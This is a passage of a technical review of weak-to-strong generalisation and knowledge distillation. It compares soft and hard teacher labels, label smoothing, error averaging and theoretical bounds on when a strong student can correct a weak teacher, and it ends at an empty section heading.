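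Now suppose the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on six inputs and 0.05 on the other four, so that it is narrowly right and confidently wrong. A student that learns the average of these soft labels gives the correct class a probability of 0.35 and gets all ten inputs wrong, whereas one that learns the average of the teacher's predicted classes gives it 0.6 and gets all ten right.

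The table gives the student's shared probability of "positive" for these labels and three variants.

| Label | Teacher gives 0.45 on six, 0.95 on four | Teacher gives 0.55 on six, 0.05 on four |
|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Sampled label, averaged over draws | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Most probable class | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Most probable class, smoothed | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Most probable class, weighted by confidence | 0.54 | 0.46 |

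Soft labels work better than hard labels when the teacher is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and worse when the reverse is true. A well-calibrated teacher should seldom be more confident in its wrong answers, because for every positive input it scores at 0.05, it should give nineteen negative inputs the same score. The weak labels of Burns and colleagues were typically well calibrated, so their students probably trained on more groups like the one in the first column. But calibration is an average over all inputs, so a calibrated teacher can still be confidently wrong on one group. If the student treats that group as a single case, soft labels will hurt its performance there.

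The smoothed row mixes each hard label with 10% of a uniform distribution, which turns 1 into 0.95 and 0 into 0.05. An average of $m$ becomes $0.9m + 0.05$, which is closer to 0.5 but on the same side of it, so smoothing cannot change the group's answer. If soft labels outperformed smoothed hard labels on a two-class task, the advantage would be hard to attribute to smoothing alone and would point to the differences in confidence between inputs.

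Weighting each hard label by the teacher's top probability restores some information about the teacher's confidence. In this example, it only just produces the same answers as the soft labels. The weighting adds the teacher's margins to the count of hard votes, so a large enough majority of low-confidence errors would still outvote the confident answers.

### What "hard label" can mean

In both columns, sampled labels have the same average as soft labels, but the student is trained on particular draws. In the first version of the example, drawing one label per input gives a positive majority 78% of the time, a tie 16% of the time and a negative majority 6% of the time. With a hundred inputs in the same proportions, a positive majority would be almost certain. Drawing fresh labels on each pass would also average out the noise. If the first draw were reused instead, a large student could memorise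 the noise in it.

The result of comparing soft labels with hard labels depends on whether the hard labels are sampled from the teacher's predicted distribution or set to its most probable class. A study could correctly find that soft labels perform no differently from sampled labels but very differently from most-probable-class labels.

Much of the distillation literature uses "hard labels" to mean the dataset's true labels. In Mandal and colleagues' experiment, these labels were more accurate than the teacher. A weak-to-strong student is never trained on true labels, and hardening a weak teacher's predictions does not produce them.

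### Removing one effect at a time

Furlanello and colleagues designed the best-known experiments for separating these effects, working mainly with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a DenseNet, a type of image classifier, on the true labels. They then trained a new network with the same architecture only on the first network's output probabilities, at a temperature of 1. This student had no more capacity than its teacher and no pretraining, but it made fewer test errors than the teacher at all four network sizes they tried.

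To find out why, they trained two further sets of students:

- For the confidence-only control, they used the true labels and weighted each example by the teacher's highest probability. The student received nothing else from the teacher.
- For the permuted control, they kept the teacher's top probability in place and shuffled the others among the remaining classes. A label of 0.6 fox, 0.3 dog and 0.1 cat might become 0.6 fox, 0.1 dog and 0.3 cat. This preserves the confidence and the softness of the label but destroys the class similarity.

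The table gives test errors in percent. The second-seed column gives results for students trained on the same soft labels from a different random starting point.

| DenseNet | Teacher | Soft labels | Soft labels, second seed | Permuted | Confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.61 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 16.62 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.26 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
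| 80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.13 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

On average, soft labels reduced the error by about 1.0 point with the first seed and 0.8 with the second. The permuted labels reduced it by about 0.4 points and confidence weighting by 0.1. Furlanello and colleagues report that confidence weighting improved three of the four networks, but one of those three is a tie in their figures, and the largest network got worse.

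Class similarity therefore seems to account for more than half of the gain, and some of the gain remains without it. This estimate is rough because changing the seed alone moved the smallest network's error by 0.66 points, more than the gain from either control on any network. The permuted labels also replace the true class similarities with false ones, which may harm the student and so make the true similarities look more valuable than they are.

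The evidence for confidence weighting is weaker still. *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (2020) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, and added two checks. One check shuffled the teacher's confidence values among the examples in each batch, and the other replaced them with random numbers between 0.5 and 1. Students trained with these meaningless weights also beat ordinary training. The paper concludes that the improvement cannot come from the teacher's confidence. Uneven weights may act as mild regularisation whatever their source.

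That conclusion holds for teachers that are nearly always right about the training data. Furlanello and colleagues note that their teachers generally reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images. With so few wrong labels, down-weighting the doubtful ones can remove very few errors. These controls did not test a weak teacher, which makes many errors on the inputs it labels and whose confidence may help to identify them, as in the ten-input example.

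### Soft labels without a useful teacher

If much of the benefit of soft labels comes from smoothing, a bad teacher should help almost as much as a good one. Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) tested this on CIFAR-100 in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*. A small network, MobileNetV2, scored 68.38% with ordinary training. It gained 2.67 points with a fully trained ResNet18 as its teacher, and 2.27 points with a ResNet18 that had made only one pass through the data and scored 15.48%. A half-trained ResNet50 with 45.82% accuracy produced a slightly larger gain than the fully trained one, 3.09 points against 2.66.

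They also reversed the usual roles. When the ordinary MobileNetV2 served as the teacher, ResNet18 improved from 75.87% to 77.28%. This looks like weak-to-strong generalisation, but the students in all of these experiments were also training on the true labels. The loss was

$$(1-\alpha)\,H(y,p)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $y$ is the true label and $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher. At a temperature of 1, this amounts to training on the single target $(1-\alpha)y+\alpha q$. Label smoothing has the same form, with a uniform distribution in place of $q$. Yuan, Tay and colleagues therefore describe distillation as label smoothing with a learned distribution.

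A teacher with 15% accuracy could do so little harm because the true labels carried most of the weight in the training targets. Yuan, Shi and colleagues report in *Learning From Biased Soft Labels* that the earlier experiments gave the teacher's outputs a weight of 0.1 and the true labels a weight of 0.9. The correct class therefore has a probability of at least 0.9 in every target, however bad the teacher is.

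In the procedure of Burns and colleagues, $\alpha$ is 1, so the true label drops out of the loss. A teacher that gives every class the same probability would then train the student to do the same. Smoothing can make a weak label safer to learn from, but the student's information about the task has to come from that label.

Yuan, Tay and colleagues went on to remove the teacher altogether. They replaced its output with a hand-made distribution that gives a high probability to the correct class and divides the rest equally. For $K$ classes and a correct class $c$, it is

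$$u(k)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } k=c\\[2pt] \dfrac{1-a}{K-1} & \text{if } k\neq c .\end{cases}$$

The reported results are comparable to those of ordinary distillation, with improvements of up to 0.65 points on ImageNet. The gain was 0.48 points for ResNeXt101, a network so large that a stronger teacher would be expensive to train. These labels contain neither class similarity nor any variation in confidence, so the remaining explanation is smoothing.

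Information about class similarity still seems to help. *Delving Deep into Label Smoothing* (2020) points out that the hand-made distribution is uniform over the wrong classes. It proposes building soft labels from the network's own predictions in the previous pass through the data. It reports better results and attributes them to the similarities between classes that these labels contain.

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) includes a control that helps separate the teacher's contribution from that of soft labels in general. On ImageNet, ResNet18 reached 70.04% accuracy with ordinary training and 71.10% with distillation from a larger network, ResNet50. The control student learned from artificial soft labels, made by adding random noise to each true label and converting the result into probabilities with a softmax. It reached 70.49%,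 so soft labels made without a teacher produced about 40% of the gain from distillation.

The students differed more in their sensitivity to colour. The researchers had trained the ResNet50 teacher on images with randomly altered colours, and it gave the same answer to an image and a recoloured copy 92.5% of the time. The ordinary student did so 71.3% of the time and the distilled student 82.1%, although neither had trained on recoloured images. The artificial soft labels raised this rate only slightly. The teacher's probabilities had therefore conveyed something specific about how it classified images that noise could not reproduce.

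These experiments use accurate teachers, true labels or both, and it is unclear how much a weak teacher could convey about which classes are similar. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) compared the softened outputs of smaller and larger teachers on five image datasets. The larger teachers spread probability more evenly over the wrong classes, but both sizes tended to rank the same wrong classes highest. This gives some reason to think a weak teacher could convey class similarity, but the comparison shows only one training image from each dataset, so it doesn't measure how common the pattern is.

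### When the teacher is often wrong

Furlanello and colleagues also trained a larger network with weaker teachers, which resembles weak-to-strong training. The student, DenseNet 90-60, has a test error of 17.69% when trained on true labels. The weakest teacher was a small Wide-ResNet with an error of 30.05%, and its student had an error of 24.93%, for a PGR of 0.41. A somewhat better teacher with an error of 25.32% produced a student with an error of 18.49%, for a PGR of 0.90.

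These students had no pretrained knowledge to elicit, but the figures overstate how much teacher error they overcame. The teachers had already trained on the true labels of the images they labelled, so they were probably much more accurate on those images than on the test set. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by having the teacher label the half of the data it had not trained on.

Distillation researchers have long mixed in some true labels to deal with a teacher's mistakes. Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, explain why this works on two-class tasks. They consider a student large enough to reach the lowest loss on every training example. Let $\rho$ be the weight on the teacher's soft label and $q$ the teacher's probability for the correct answer. At a temperature of 1, the student ends up with

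$$p=\rho\,q+(1-\rho),$$

which is never below $1-\rho$. If at least half of the weight is on the true label, the student gets the training example right however wrong the teacher is. For instance, a teacher that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 leads to 0.19 when $\rho$ is 0.9, and to 0.55 when $\rho$ is 0.5.

The correction depends entirely on the hard label being true. If the hard label is instead the teacher's own most probable class, the second term disappears in this example, and the student ends up at $0.1\rho$, more confident in the mistake than the teacher was. Advice to mix hard labels into distillation therefore doesn't apply to weak-to-strong training, where the only hard labels come from the teacher.

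Ji and Zhu also found that hard labels are harder to learn from a limited number of examples, because they jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary between the two classes, while the teacher's probability changes gradually. In their simulations with a teacher whose answers count as correct by definition, the student's rate of disagreement with the teacher fell faster with pure soft labels as the number of examples grew. Stopping the teacher's training early made its outputs smoother and even easier to learn, but less detailed near the boundary.

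This efficiency is a benefit when the teacher is perfect. With a weak teacher it is also a drawback, because a student that needs fewer examples to match its teacher also needs fewer to copy its errors. Ji and Zhu's results with imperfect teachers fit this. On both artificial data and CIFAR-10, adding some true labels to the soft labels improved the student. Their analysis suggests that true labels stop helping at around the point where the teacher becomes more accurate than any student trained on true labels alone.

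Furlanello and colleagues saw a related problem in language modelling. Their students improved only when the loss included the real text as well as the teacher's predictions. They suggest this was because the teachers, unlike those for CIFAR, were still far from fitting their training data.

### How a soft label can be useful when its top class is wrong

A soft label can also indicate the right class when its top-ranked class is wrong. Yuan, Shi and colleagues built teachers to exploit this, with accuracy below 30% on CIFAR-10. Their students, trained without true labels, reached about 90%, compared with 95.29% for training on the true labels.

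The teachers were unusual, however, because their training penalised them both for ranking the correct class first and for letting it fall out of the top few. The other top places were filled with classes chosen at random. One photograph of a bird might get a label with frog first, bird second and truck third, and the next might get ship, bird and deer. If two of the nine wrong classes appear at random each time, any particular one appears in only 22% of the labels, while "bird" appears in all of them. A student that learns from many bird photographs can therefore recover the right class. The researchers needed the true labels to build such a teacher, and its labels still contained information about the right answer, even though a simple accuracy score would count them as wrong.

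Yuan, Shi and colleagues derived general conditions from this idea. They reduce each soft label to the set of its $k$ most probable classes, and define two quantities:

- The unreliability $\eta_k$ is the probability that the true class is missing from the set.
- The ambiguity $\gamma_k$ is the highest probability, over all classes, that a class appears in the set when it is not the true one.

Their main theorem says that a student can learn the task to any desired accuracy, given enough examples, if $\eta_k+\gamma_k<1$ for some $k$ smaller than the number of classes. In a supporting experiment on CIFAR-10, they gave students random sets of candidate classes. With unreliability and ambiguity both at 0.1, the student scored 93.98%. Raising unreliability to 0.5, so that the true class was missing half the time, reduced this only to 91.94%. Raising ambiguity to 0.5 instead, which added more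 wrong candidates, reduced it to 85.11%.

With two classes, $k$ can only be 1, so the set contains just the teacher's answer. Unreliability is then the teacher's error rate, and ambiguity is the higher of its error rates on the two classes. The probabilities no longer affect the condition, and the set can't include a right answer that the teacher ranked second. If the teacher is equally accurate on both classes, the condition requires it to be right more than half the time.

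That cannot be enough for every teacher, since a student that copied the teacher exactly would fit all the labels and keep all the errors. The theorem avoids this problem by using probabilities over all teachers with a given unreliability, which in effect treats the errors as scattered. A real weak teacher may make the same mistake on every input of a certain kind, and the two quantities can be the same for that teacher as for one whose errors are random.

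### Soft labels can hide differences in the data

The type of label also affects what an experiment can reveal about the rest of the training setup. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) shows this for dataset distillation, which tries to replace a large training set with a much smaller one that works nearly as well. The researchers trained ResNet18 on small versions of ImageNet and varied both the images and the labels. Some versions contained real photographs selected using a difficulty score called EL2N, while others contained synthetic images, including some generated by a method called SRe2L.

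The table gives accuracy in percent with 100 images per class. In the last column, the teacher supplied a new soft label for each altered copy of an image that the student saw during training.

| Training images | True labels | One soft label per image | Soft label for every altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest by EL2N | 12.75 | 52.36 | 62.05 |
| SRe2L, synthetic | 14.89 | 37.33 | 61.38 |
| Random | 40.89 | 55.65 | 62.87 |
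| Best difficulty by EL2N | 47.18 | 56.05 | 63.32 |

With true labels, the best selection of photographs beat the hardest one by more than 34 points. One soft label per image reduced the difference to under 4 points, and repeated soft labels reduced it to 1.3. Synthetic images did much worse than the photographs with one soft label per image, but matched them with repeated labels. Training on the full dataset with true labels and the same amount of computation gave 65.91%.

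Dey and colleagues trace the effect of fixed soft labels to the size of the student's errors. They measure these errors with EL2N, the average distance between the student's probabilities and the label during training. This distance varies widely between images when the student trains on true labels, but soft labels make it similar for most images, so they contribute about equally to what the student learns. Soft labels also carry information the teacher learned from images outside the student's training subset, as in Hinton and colleagues' speech experiment.

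Soft labels did not always narrow the gap between image sets. On TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset, students trained on one set of synthetic images with 50 examples per class scored 12.66% with true labels and 10.18% with soft ones, while those trained on random photographs rose from 18.62% to 36.87%. A weak teacher also has less knowledge to add than one trained on the whole of ImageNet, so its soft labels would probably hide less of the difference between image sets.

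The same problem could still affect weak-to-strong research. Two ways of choosing which inputs the weak teacher labels might produce equally good students only because the labels are soft and the teacher's probabilities make up for the difference in inputs. If a human supervisor gave single answers instead, one method could produce a better student than the other.

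## How a student can correct a teacher's errors from hard labels alone

A student can outscore its teacher without ever seeing the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a student cannot tell 11 inputs apart, all truly positive, and the teacher's most probable class is wrong on each of them 30% of the time, independently of the others. The student has to give all 11 the same answer, and the answer that fits the labels best is the majority label. The majority is wrong only when at least six of the 11 labels are wrong, which has a probability of

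$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.3^{k}\,0.7^{11-k}\approx 0.078 .$$

In this simplest case of error averaging, the student is therefore wrong about 8% of the time, although 30% of its labels are wrong.

If a student beats its teacher after training on most-probable-class labels, the gain can't come from information in the teacher's probabilities or from the softness of the labels. This holds only if the experimenters don't use the probabilities anywhere else, for example to choose the training inputs. It doesn't hold for sampled labels, because the share of positive labels among similar inputs reveals the teacher's average confidence. A gain from hard labels also doesn't prove elicitation, since the student in the example knew nothing about the right answer and only treated the 11 inputs as alike.

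The result depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the teacher gets every input wrong in 20% of such groups and makes scattered errors on 12.5% of inputs in the rest, so its overall error rate is still 30%. The majority vote removes almost all of the scattered errors but none of the shared ones, so the student is wrong about 20% of the time. In a group where the teacher has an independent 60% chance of being wrong on each input, voting makes things worse, because the majority is wrong 75% of the time.

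Real teachers make both kinds of error. Burns and colleagues note that a weak model's mistakes are much harder to deal with than uniform label noise because they depend on the input. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei study one likely source of shared errors, a teacher fine-tuned on data that under-represents a minority group. If such a teacher mislabels most of that group, a student that treats the group's members as alike will learn the mistake.

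### The same label accuracy with different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of a teacher's errors matters, using hard labels throughout. They trained linear classifiers to judge whether an answer to a science question was correct. The classifiers' inputs came from a mid-sized GPT-4-family model's internal representation of each question, which is a long list of numbers called features. Each weak teacher used only the first n features, with n ranging from 10 to 1,000 across teachers. The student used all the features, so it could reproduce any teacher exactly by ignoring the extra ones. The teachers trained on 10,000 correct labels and then labelled the remaining 13,000 questions, with accuracies from about 58% to 85%.

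Students trained on these labels did not improve substantially on their teachers. They agreed with their teachers much more often than the teachers were right, so they had learned the errors. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students had limited data and light regularisation.

Burns and colleagues then made new labels by flipping correct ones at random until they matched each teacher's accuracy. Students trained on these were substantially more accurate than their labels. The student's features, the label type and the label accuracy were the same as before, so the pattern of errors must explain the difference.

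The researchers combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of the 300-feature teacher, which was right about 80% of the time. Flipping a tenth of the labels would lower their accuracy to about 74%. Students trained on the flipped labels recovered roughly the teacher's accuracy. They had removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own, so they were more accurate than their training labels but not more accurate than the teacher.

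Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three of their language tasks, this time with full fine-tuning. They started from the correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate, choosing which ones to flip in five ways:

- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- where the strong ceiling model was confidently right

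PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, although they were all equally accurate. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the signal in the labels but not the errors. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, a rule that a language model can easily pick up, students learned them quickly. Students trained on a real weak model's labels were in between, improving at first and then learning the teacher's mistakes. The comparison with the real weak model is less clean, because the researchers produced its labels in their usual way, which on language tasks gives soft labels, while flipping correct labels gives hard ones.

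In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak teacher's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked for the student's own view. The student could then copy the teacher just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The student's pretraining had not changed, so having the relevant knowledge was not enough to produce a gain when copying was this easy. Burns and colleagues worry that this test may be closer to the real problem than their main experiments, since future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say.

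### Neighbours with the right label

A weak model makes the same mistake each time it sees the same input. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) therefore treats the teacher as a fixed rule that gives each input a hard label or abstains, rather than assuming that its errors are random noise. In this theory, whether a student can correct the teacher depends on which inputs are close to each other.

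Each input has a set of neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. A student is stable at an input if it gives the input and its neighbours the same answer. Suppose the teacher labels a review wrongly but labels its three neighbours correctly. A student that is stable at this review can copy the mistake only by getting the neighbours wrong too, which means disagreeing with three of the teacher's labels. If it corrects the mistake, it disagrees with only one, so it fits the labels better.

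The theorem considers the inputs of one class at a time. Let $\alpha$ be the share of labelled inputs in the class that the teacher gets wrong, which must be below one half, and let $D$ be the share on which the student disagrees with its labels. There are two main conditions:

- Expansion: correctly and wrongly labelled inputs must be close neighbours. If a large enough set makes up a share $s$ of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must make up more than $c\,s$ of the wrongly labelled ones. This has to hold only for sets that the student's possible classifiers can produce.
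- Stability: the student must be stable on all but a small share $v$ of the labelled inputs.

If the student also fits its labels reasonably well, then

$$\text{student error}\ \le\ D+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,v .$$

Without the two conditions, the best available upper bound on the student's error is $D+\alpha$, which is never below the teacher's error. With $\alpha = 0.11$, $D = 0.12$, $c = 0.85$ and a fully stable student, that bound is 0.23. The theorem lowers it to 0.09, so the student must be more accurate than its teacher.

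Earlier theories of this kind required students to give nearly every input the same answer as all of its neighbours. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours, which is more realistic for a neural network.

The same reasoning extends to inputs on which the teacher abstains. If these have labelled neighbours, a stable student carries its answers over to them. The theorem asks for neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled inputs, so that the unlabelled region reflects the mix of labels nearby. The bound on the student's error there is

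$$\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)v'+\max\left(q,\ \frac{D-c\,\alpha}{c\,(1-2\alpha)}\right),$$

where $v'$ is the share of unlabelled inputs at which the student is unstable, and $q$ is the size below which a set need not have enough neighbours. A student that got every input right would disagree with its labels exactly as often as they were wrong, so $D$ would equal $\alpha$. With $c = 1$ and full stability, the bound is then just $q$.

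Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", labelled it negative if the reverse, and otherwise abstained. The student was a linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into lists of numbers. The table gives the student's worst result over five training runs.

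| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion, $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Teacher error, labelled reviews | 11% | 33% |
| Student disagreement with labels | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on student error, labelled reviews | 5% | 37% |
| Student error, labelled reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Bound on student error, unlabelled reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Student error, unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

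The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The bounds, which come from slightly tighter versions of the theorems, correctly distinguished the two cases. If both classes were equally common among the labelled reviews, the student's overall error would be about 20%, against 22% for the teacher. The larger benefit was on the reviews the teacher could not label at all, where the student did much better than guessing.

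Two classes from one dataset are limited evidence for the theory. The value of $c$ is also uncertain, because checking every set of inputs is infeasible. Lang and colleagues trained classifiers on many samples of the data and took the lowest value they found, so the true value may be lower and the guarantee weaker.

The choice of student matters as much as the labels. Lang and colleagues describe a student that sees only which words a review contains. It could fit the teacher's labels perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and learn nothing else. Regularisation might prevent this by spreading the weight over words that often appear alongside those two. A student with no pretrained representation might therefore also improve on its teacher, but only if its training discouraged the simplest way of copying the teacher.

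### Learning patterns that the teacher cannot see

The theorem doesn't explain where correctly labelled neighbours come from. Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, propose an explanation based on two kinds of pattern in the data. The teacher and the student can both use the easy patterns, but only the student can use the hard ones. An input may contain either or both, and the overlap density is the share of inputs that contain both.

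The teacher labels the overlapping inputs accurately by using their easy patterns. The student learns to associate the hard patterns in the same inputs with those labels. It can then correctly label inputs that contain only a hard pattern, where the teacher's labels are very unreliable. In terms of the earlier theorem, the overlapping inputs are the correctly labelled neighbours of the wrongly labelled hard ones. Only the overlapping inputs help the student learn a hard pattern, and they may be a small fraction of the dataset.

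Shin and colleagues state this theory for class labels. They tested it on real datasets and in a logistic regression simulation, where they could control which inputs overlapped. In the simulation, they set the hard features to zero for the teacher and gradually added overlapping inputs to 100 easy and 100 hard ones. The student gained mostly on the hard inputs, as predicted. With few overlapping inputs, it did worse than its teacher on the easy inputs because it had learned from wrong labels on the hard ones. This student had no pretraining, so it had no prior knowledge to elicit. It had access to features that the teacher lacked, and it learned from the teacher's labels how those features related to the classes.

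With real language models, no one knows in advance which inputs overlap. Shin and colleagues estimated which ones do by treating inputs on which the teacher had low confidence as hard, then looking for inputs on which it was confident but whose features resembled those of the hard inputs. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the student, with linear classifiers on fixed features. They then varied the share of overlapping inputs in the training data. Across 19 datasets, the student's accuracy generally rose with that share. The student could do worse than the teacher when the share was low, and sometimes came close to the strong ceiling when it was high.

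The method uses the teacher's confidence to select the training inputs, so the teacher's probabilities would affect what the student learned even if every training label were hard. The results support the idea that overlapping inputs matter, but they do not show that students can achieve these gains from hard labels alone.

### Fitting every wrong label and still improving

In the theory of Lang and colleagues, the student improves on the teacher because it can't fit all of the teacher's mistakes. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a student can improve even when it fits every label exactly, including the wrong ones. This is known as benign overfitting, and it can occur when a model has many more features than training examples. The student can then fit each wrong label by making small adjustments to many unimportant features,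 and these adjustments have little effect on its answers to new inputs.

In this model, the true class depends on one direction in a high-dimensional space. The student's features vary more along this direction than the teacher's, which represents the benefit of better pretraining. The teacher learns from $n$ correct labels and then assigns hard labels to a larger set of $n^u$ inputs, with $u > 1$. The student is fitted with the smallest weights that match all the teacher's labels. Its features include all the teacher's features, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly.

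The student's score on a new input is a mixture of signal and noise. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of the true direction's contribution to that of everything else, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan(\lambda).$$

A ratio of 1 gives 75% accuracy and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. Wu and Sahai show that under suitable conditions, as the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches 50%, while the student's approaches 100% if $u$ is above a certain threshold and 50% if it is below. The student can succeed because a large number of the teacher's labels together carry enough information about the truth, even though each label carries almost none.

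This seems to conflict with the linear-classifier experiment of Burns and colleagues, in which students that could reproduce their teachers gained little. The ratio of labels to features may explain the difference. Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to imitate its teacher once the labels far outnumber the features. The choice of features may also explain it, since the student used its teacher's features at the same scale, plus some extra ones, and nothing gave the true direction more weight.

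With two classes, replacing the hard labels with the teacher's real-valued scores would change only constants in Wu and Sahai's results, not whether the student succeeds. The difference could be larger with many classes, because a label that names a single class gives very little information about each of the others. Wu and Sahai therefore consider labels that mark several classes as positive for the same input. They argue that training on such labels from a weak teacher can sometimes succeed where training on the same number of correct single-class labels would fail. They link this to the use of soft labels in distillation.

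### Teachers and students with different features

A teacher's errors can act like independent noise for a student that relies on different features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of recognising a car's make from a photograph. If the teacher relies on the shape of the body, its errors will be related to shape. They average out for a student that relies on the logo, because they are unrelated to the features it uses.

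Dong and colleagues analyse this for regression, so their labels are real-valued. They assume that both models have good enough features for the task, and that the teacher's error comes mainly from noise in the $n$ labels it learned from. The teacher uses $d_w$ relevant dimensions and the student $d_s$, and $d_o$ measures how much the two sets overlap. The student trains on $N$ labels from the teacher. Up to a common factor, the variances are

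$$\text{teacher: } \frac{d_w}{n},\qquad \text{student: } \frac{d_o}{n}+\frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w-d_o}{n}.$$

The student inherits the teacher's errors in the dimensions they share. It multiplies the variance from the teacher's other dimensions by $d_s/N$, where $d_s$ is the number of dimensions the student uses and $N$ is the number of labels it trains on. Suppose the teacher uses 100 dimensions and learned from 1,000 labels, and the student uses 20 dimensions, shares 10 of them with the teacher and trains on 2,000 labels. The teacher's variance is 0.1 and the student's is about 0.011. Almost all of the student's variance comes from the shared dimensions, so more labels from the same teacher would hardly reduce it.

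If the student and teacher use the same dimensions, $d_o$ equals $d_w$ and the student's variance equals the teacher's. Wu and Sahai similarly conclude that a model with the same features as its teacher cannot improve itself in this way. Both theories therefore predict no gain for a same-size student, as long as training does not change its features. Furlanello and colleagues' students did improve on teachers with the same architecture, but they learned their features from scratch and trained on soft labels, so their gains are consistent with the prediction.

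Dong and colleagues' result concerns real-valued labels, while the results of Lang and colleagues and of Wu and Sahai are for hard labels. Error averaging therefore doesn't depend on the label type, and finding it in a soft-label experiment would not show that the probabilities caused the gain.

### Whether error averaging counts as generalisation

One could object that averaging only cleans up labels. If so, grouping similar inputs and taking the majority label in each group would give the same improvement without a strong model, and a gain from averaging would be little evidence of what a capable student can do with weak supervision.

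But averaging helps only if the grouped inputs share the same true answer. If a student grouped film reviews by genre, each group would contain both positive and negative reviews, and the majority label would be wrong for many of them. Grouping them by sentiment requires a representation in which sentiment is prominent, which SentenceBERT's pretraining supplied in the film-review experiment. Lang and colleagues also used pretrained language models, including GPT-4, to generate the paraphrases that counted as neighbours.

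The student therefore already knows more about the task if it needs fewer groups. Suppose its representation divides the inputs into just two groups that match the two classes. With 11 labels per group, each independently wrong 30% of the time, 22 labels are enough to name both groups correctly about 85% of the time. The labels contribute almost nothing except the names, so this amounts to elicitation, though the mechanism differs. If the representation instead has 1,000 small groups and no indication of which ones belong together, the student needs 11,000 labels and still gets about 78 groups wrong. Most of its knowledge of the task then comes from the teacher, and pretraining has only helped it remove noise.

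## What the strong student already knows from pretraining

Burns and colleagues expect elicitation to work because a model that can write complicated code should also have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked, so the weak teacher doesn't have to teach it that.

If elicitation explains the gain, three things should follow:

- With the teacher's labels held fixed, a student with better pretraining should gain more.
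- Most of the gain should remain when hard labels replace soft ones, because single classes are enough to indicate the task.
- A student with the same architecture but random starting weights should gain much less.

We would expect similar results from error averaging, since it also depends on the student's representation. But averaging can't fix a mistake that the teacher makes across a whole group of inputs, whereas a student that recognises the task from other inputs could fix it using its own knowledge.

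### Prompting with five weak labels

Prompting leaves a model's weights unchanged, so it gives a rough idea of what the model can already do. Burns and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning on seven of their language tasks. The zero-shot prompt contained an instruction and the input, and the five-shot prompt added five labelled examples. With correct labels, both prompts did poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply for the larger models. For the largest, five-shot prompting was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks.

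They then took the five labels from a weak teacher. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels and rose with the teacher's quality. Small students did badly, but the largest did about as well as students fine-tuned on the full set of weak labels, and sometimes better. Fine-tuning with the added confidence loss still generally beat prompting.

Five labels leave little room for error averaging. Even if all five belonged to one group, a teacher that was independently right 70% of the time would produce a correct majority only 84% of the time. The teacher's confidence probably had no effect either, because the prompts specify an answer of 1 or 0 and the examples presumably used the same format. The largest students' performance therefore fits elicitation better than either alternative. However, wrong labels lowered accuracy, so the labels did more than identify the task.

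The strong model's knowledge of these tasks may also have been unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the pretraining data contained science questions similar to those in one of their datasets. They call this pretraining leakage and suspect that it helps prompting more than fine-tuning, though they had not tested this. Knowledge that nobody has written down as questions and answers may be harder for a model to apply.

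In another experiment, they removed teacher errors by training models on correct labels, but only for easy examples. On the language tasks, they defined easy examples as those that small models consistently got right. They kept the number of examples constant. Large models trained this way often did well on the full test set, although including harder examples generally raised accuracy. There were no label errors to average out, so the students must have generalised from easy cases to hard ones, using either what they already knew or a rule they learned from the easy cases.

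The chess results help distinguish these possibilities. Models fine-tuned on easy puzzles improved on the test set overall, but on puzzles rated 2000 or above they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Their skill on hard puzzles came from pretraining, and easy examples didn't bring out any more of it.

### Representations before and after weak training

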